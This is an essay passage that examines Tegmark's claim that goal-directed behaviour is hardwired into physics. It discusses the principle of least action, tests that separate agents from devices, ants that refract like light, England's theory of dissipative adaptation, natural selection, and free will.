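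On this view the system doesn't have to know in advance which path has the least action, or choose it, because it tries every path. Terekhovich says that the principle's significance lies in this combining of possibilities and not in any "mystic economy of nature". His account requires a second realm of reality, and he gives no observation that would show whether it exists. He also admits that essence can't simply be the opposite of action, since the actual path sometimes has the larger action. If he is right, though, his theory removes the choosing that made nature look purposeful. He also takes up Ken Wharton's suggestion that whole histories of the universe might be determined at once rather than moment by moment. In that case, neither the future nor the past would act on the present.

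Glick treats the action principle as a real explanation without adding a second realm. He borrows the idea of explanation by constraint from the philosopher Marc Lange. A constraint limits which laws of motion are possible, so it would still hold if the laws were different, while a coincidence probably wouldn't. Glick thinks least action may be a constraint, partly because it survived the change from Newton's mechanics to relativity. This is weaker evidence if physicists can adjust the action to fit almost any law, and he accepts that it is hard to say exactly what has stayed the same.

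Glick concludes that explanations from least action are neither causal nor teleological in the familiar sense. He leaves open whether they are teleological in a broader sense, though he finds nothing "best" about a path whose action is merely stationary. He thinks Fermat's principle fits a teleological reading better because light takes the quickest path, but the round mirror shows that it doesn't always do so. For Glick, the closest comparison is conservation of energy, which also limits what a system can do over its whole history. A frictionless pendulum keeps the same total energy however long it swings, but nobody supposes that this is its aim.

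## Do the goals of animals and machines come from the laws of physics?

People and animals have goals even if nature doesn't, and they are made of the same particles as everything else. In step 4, Tegmark concludes that this is unsurprising because goal-oriented behavior was in the laws of physics from the start. Whether he is right depends on what a lifeguard has that a ray of light lacks, and on how she came to have it.

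### Agents and devices

By Tegmark's definition, his soccer ball has no goal only because the mathematics is easier when we explain its flight by the kick than by the action principle. In *Intentions*, a page of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky noted that we can predict a rolling ball perfectly by treating it as a machine whose goal is to reduce its own energy. He thought there was no deeper answer to whether such a thing "really" wants anything, because the distinction exists only in an observer's mind.

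In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) found a way to measure which explanation is easier. They call a system a device if a rule for reacting to inputs describes it best, and an agent if a goal does. A falling stone is a device, because wanting to reach the ground wouldn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the rule "heat the room when it's too cold" and the goal "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. One of the networks in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, only reacts to the current position. It still counts as an agent, because a full description of its reactions would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short.

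To test the idea, they moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. One set of explanations contained rules that determine each move based on the previous move and the kind of square ahead. The other contained four goals, one for each balloon, with an allowance for mistakes. They calculated how probable the triangle's moves were under each set. The scores below are negative logarithms of those probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation.

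| Path of the triangle | Score as device | Score as agent |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Toward one balloon, then off to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight run to a balloon, the difference means odds of more than 900 to 1 in favor of an agent. Light behaves more like the triangle that turns at walls, because the rule "go straight, and bend by this much at the surface" fully describes how it reacts to what lies ahead. The goal "get to B as fast as possible" is about as short as that rule, so light is probably a borderline case, like the thermostat. The ball is a device, like the stone.

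Tegmark would probably reply that he means very little by "goal". Later in the chapter, he writes that nonliving matter can have goals "at least in this weak sense", and he invites readers who are uncomfortable saying that a missile has a goal to read "purpose" instead. This reply defends the claim that light has a goal, but it weakens step 4. If a goal is only a convenient way of describing something, finding goals in light doesn't explain how anything came to want things.

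Richer rejects the weak sense as "just plain wrong". He imagines a swift that darts about catching insects until someone shoots it and it falls. The bird itself had a goal when it was hunting. We can describe its fall concisely by where it ends, but that endpoint is a goal only in the mind of the person describing it. Richer also finds a mistake in the logic. Someone in a hurry to reach a swimmer will take the quickest route, but it doesn't follow that anything taking the quickest route is in a hurry.

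### Getting around a wall

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James offered a test that depends less on who is describing the behavior. Romeo moves toward Juliet in as straight a line as iron filings move toward a magnet. But if a card covers the magnet, the filings stay pressed against the card, while Romeo soon finds a way over a wall. Romeo's goal is fixed but "the path may be modified indefinitely", whereas the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing is in the way.

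A lifeguard who meets a fence goes around it to reach the swimmer, whereas a screen across a ray's path stops the ray. Some light does get around the screen's edges, as Arago's bright spot showed, but it spreads through the whole region behind the screen and is no stronger at the place someone wants it to reach.

In 1943, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued that a machine could behave purposefully, and that purposeful behavior requires negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the system's course. A heat-seeking missile meets this requirement because it turns when its target turns. Tegmark's mousetrap does not, and neither does the light ray, since no signal from B steers it. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the idea to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The predictor was not a success,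 but the 1943 essay became central to cybernetics, a new field that studied complex systems.

Feedback alone may be too easy a test of whether something has a goal. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom when we push it aside, as if correcting an error. But a marble that settles in a shallow dip next to a deeper one stays there, because it can't climb the ridge between them. It fails James's test even if we count its rolling back as feedback.

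Minsky wrote that before we say something wants a tower, we should make sure it contains something like a description of a tower, and a mechanism that persists until the tower exists. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for something of this kind in GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI. They asked it to move through grids to a goal square. It did about equally well when they rotated a grid or swapped the start and the goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key first and reached the goal every time. But when they removed the door and left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were toward the key.

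The researchers could also reconstruct a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were mostly consistent with this map. A lifeguard also has some idea of where the swimmer is, but a ray of light has nothing inside it that could hold a map showing its endpoint, B.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such test can be objective. They imagine a mouse in a maze where every path ends in a black hole. Wandering at random then reaches the black hole as well as any other behavior, so a wandering mouse may count as seeking it, depending on how we set up the problem. It is also hard to say exactly which goal a system has, such as whether a tennis player wants to win or to win by a certain margin. They conclude that these measures show only how well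 a formal model fits a system. Their examples make it doubtful that we can always name a system's goal precisely, but they don't remove the difference between Romeo and the filings. If goals do depend on the model we choose, it is harder to see how they could be "hardwired" into physics.

### Ants that bend like light

Ants can take nearly the same path as light for different reasons. Oettler, Schmid and colleagues (2013), in *Fermat's Principle of Least Time Predicts Refraction of Ant Trails*, let little fire ants walk from one corner of an arena to food in the opposite corner, with a different floor in each half. The ants averaged 4.9 mm per second on smooth plastic, 3.0 on smooth felt and 1.7 on rough felt. Three colonies each tried three pairs of floors, with the food in two positions, making 18 trials. Each trial lasted a week, in darkness so that the ants couldn't see the food.

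The researchers used the ants' walking speeds to calculate the fastest route, then compared it with the trails on the last three days. In 17 of the 18 trials, the trail bent away from the straight line in the predicted direction, and in 15 its angle was closer to the fastest route's than to the straight line's. Overall, the angles did not differ significantly from the prediction, but with so few trials, that doesn't show that the ants found the exact optimum, and in most cases they didn't.

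Oettler and colleagues suggest that the first trails form by chance. Ants on a quicker trail reinforce it faster with pheromone, a scent that attracts other ants, while the scent on the slower trails evaporates. This process doesn't require any ant to compare the routes. The researchers did not watch the trails form, so their explanation was a hypothesis.

In *Trails of ants converge or diverge through lens-shaped impediments*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2020) put lens-shaped pieces of Velcro between carpenter ants and their food. The ants spread out more when crossing a convex piece than a concave one, because a wide range of routes across the convex piece take almost the same time. Light passing through a convex lens to a given point spreads out for the same reason. In their mathematical model, the traffic on a trail that takes time T is proportional to (1/T)<sup>k</sup>, and the model fits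 the results when k is 12 to 14. At k = 13, a trail that takes 5 percent longer gets about half the traffic. Choi and colleagues warn that ants also tend to follow edges, which could explain some of the pattern.

Ants and light waves both cover many paths, most of which are eliminated, but by different mechanisms. Interference cancels the light on the slower paths, while ants stop using slower trails because those trails get less scent. If light obeyed some other law, the ants' trail would still bend, because the quicker route would still bring them home sooner. The resemblance comes from the geometry of the problem, so it gives no reason to think that the ants' behavior comes from the laws of optics.

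### Why entropy rises

Tegmark's real link between physics and life is entropy, but the second law of thermodynamics, which describes the rise of entropy, is very different from Fermat's principle. Fermat's principle picks out a path between two given points and works equally well in reverse. The second law has a direction in time and doesn't determine which path a system takes.

The spreading of a gas is also a matter of probability. If 100 gas molecules move randomly in a box, the chance of finding all of them in the left half is less than 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>, while the chance of finding between 40 and 60 there is about 96 percent. A gas that starts on the left will spread out because there are far more ways for the molecules to be spread out than to be on one side, even though no individual molecule tends toward the right. Milk mixes into coffee for the same reason.

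The second law of thermodynamics doesn't determine how fast entropy increases, so Tegmark's spilled sugar can lie on the floor for years. His claim that the cosmos "invented life to help it approach heat death faster" therefore needs support beyond the second law, and he takes that support from Jeremy England.

### What England derived

England starts from a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. When matter exchanges heat with surroundings at temperature T, a change that releases heat Q is e<sup>Q/kT</sup> times as likely as its exact reversal, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, this factor is more than 10<sup>37</sup> if Q is the energy of one photon of green light.

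England then considers matter that starts in a state A while an outside source, such as sunlight or a shaking force, drives it. The relative chance of its ending up in state B or state C is given by

ln [p(A→B) / p(A→C)] = (E<sub>C</sub> − E<sub>B</sub>)/kT + ln [p(B→A) / p(C→A)] + ln [⟨e<sup>−W/kT</sup>⟩<sub>AC</sub> / ⟨e<sup>−W/kT</sup>⟩<sub>AB</sub>]

The first term favors the state with less energy. The second compares the chances of the reverse transitions, so it favors a state that is easy to move into and out of. In the third, W is the work that the matter absorbs from the source as it reaches the state, and the angle brackets mean an average over all the paths it could take. This term favors a state that the matter reaches by absorbing a lot of work. If the other two terms are equal, the matter will probably end up in a state with a history of absorbing and dissipating energy well.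 But they needn't be equal, and the second is extremely hard to calculate for anything complicated.

In his 2015 article *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly*, England warned that matter may not be able to keep absorbing work after it has absorbed a lot. Sound can make a wine glass vibrate strongly and then break it, and England wrote that the most likely outcome is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". We therefore can't assume that dissipation increases over time. He added that rare histories with very little dissipation can skew the averages, and that close to equilibrium his theory agrees with an older principle of minimum entropy production.

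Tegmark, writing two years later, left these warnings out. He wrote that molecules in sunlight would tend to "get better and better at absorbing sunlight", and that nature appears to have a built-in goal of producing increasingly lifelike systems. England chooses his words more carefully. According to Nautilus' *How Do You Say Life in Physics* (2016), he avoids even "information" because he considers it too loaded.

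A 2017 simulation by Tal Kachman, Jeremy Owen and England provides some evidence for the effect. Particles reacted with one another while a periodic force drove them, and structures emerged that resonated at the frequency of the force. The extra work these structures absorbed helped to stabilize them. This is a kind of adaptation, but a much simpler one than an organism looking for food.

More dissipation doesn't always help living things, either. In *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (2018), Marco Baiesi and Christian Maes studied models of molecular motors, daily biological clocks and the way senses adjust to a constant signal. Under some conditions, each worked worse as dissipation increased.

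England's later work also put less weight on dissipation. In *Low rattling* (2021), Pavel Chvykov, England and colleagues proposed that driven matter tends to settle into arrangements where the driving force causes little random motion, or "rattling". They tested this with small robots that flapped their arms and pushed one another around inside a ring. The robots spent much of their time in orderly, repeating patterns with low rattling. An arrangement can have low rattling without absorbing much energy, so the theory supports Tegmark's idea that order can arise without life, but not his idea that dissipation is the goal.

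### Selection and design

*How Life (and Death) Spring From Disorder* (Quanta Magazine, 2017) contrasts a cannonball dropped from the Tower of Pisa, which lands where physics predicts, with a pigeon, which doesn't. The pigeon obeys the same laws, but to predict where it will go, it helps to know that it looks for food and avoids hawks. Natural selection explains this behavior. Pigeons vary and pass on their differences, and those that found food and escaped hawks left more young. The laws of physics allow this process, but they don't include the history of which birds survived.

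Tegmark connects natural selection to physics by treating replication as a subgoal of dissipation. But selection can also favor organisms that dissipate less. When food runs short, some bacteria turn into spores, which dissipate almost nothing, sometimes for years, and start growing again when conditions improve. Selection favored spores because they leave descendants. Life also may not make a planet much better at dissipating energy. The open ocean absorbs more than 90 percent of the sunlight that falls on it, more than most forests do, and would turn it into heat even without life.

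Tegmark could answer that replication has become independent of the goal it originally served, as he thinks human feelings have. But feelings such as hunger spread because they helped our ancestors reproduce. For replication to be a subgoal in the same way, it must have spread because it increased dissipation, whereas in Darwin's theory it spreads because copies make more copies.

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, base goals on the way an organism maintains itself rather than on selection. On either view, an organism can get things wrong in ways that light can't, by failing to do what its parts evolved to do or by failing to maintain itself.

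Machines get their goals from people, directly or through training. A stove and a refrigerator obey the same laws of physics but do opposite jobs, so those jobs must come from their designers rather than from the laws. People choose the score that training improves, but they don't fully control what the trained system learns to pursue. The language model that went after the useless key is a small example.

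### Wyatt's question

John Wyatt (2020), a British doctor and ethicist, raises a different problem in a review of *Life 3.0*. Tegmark writes that life's ultimate goals are not predestined and that we have "the freedom and power to shape them". Wyatt asks how humans could have genuine freedom or power in a universe that contains only physics. The question is fair because Tegmark described everything in 2014 as "simply an arrangement of elementary particles".

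Wyatt doesn't argue that the question has no answer. Many philosophers think people are free if their choices respond to reasons and affect what happens. In that sense the lifeguard is free even if physics governs every particle in her, because she would have stayed in her chair if she had seen that the swimmer was only waving. Others think she is really free only if she could have stayed there given exactly the same past and laws, so this answer won't satisfy them.

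Tegmark's use of "hardwired" makes Wyatt's question harder for Tegmark to answer. If the laws of physics only make goals possible, people may still be able to decide which ones to pursue. But if life's goals were in the laws from the start, Tegmark has to explain how we can still shape them.
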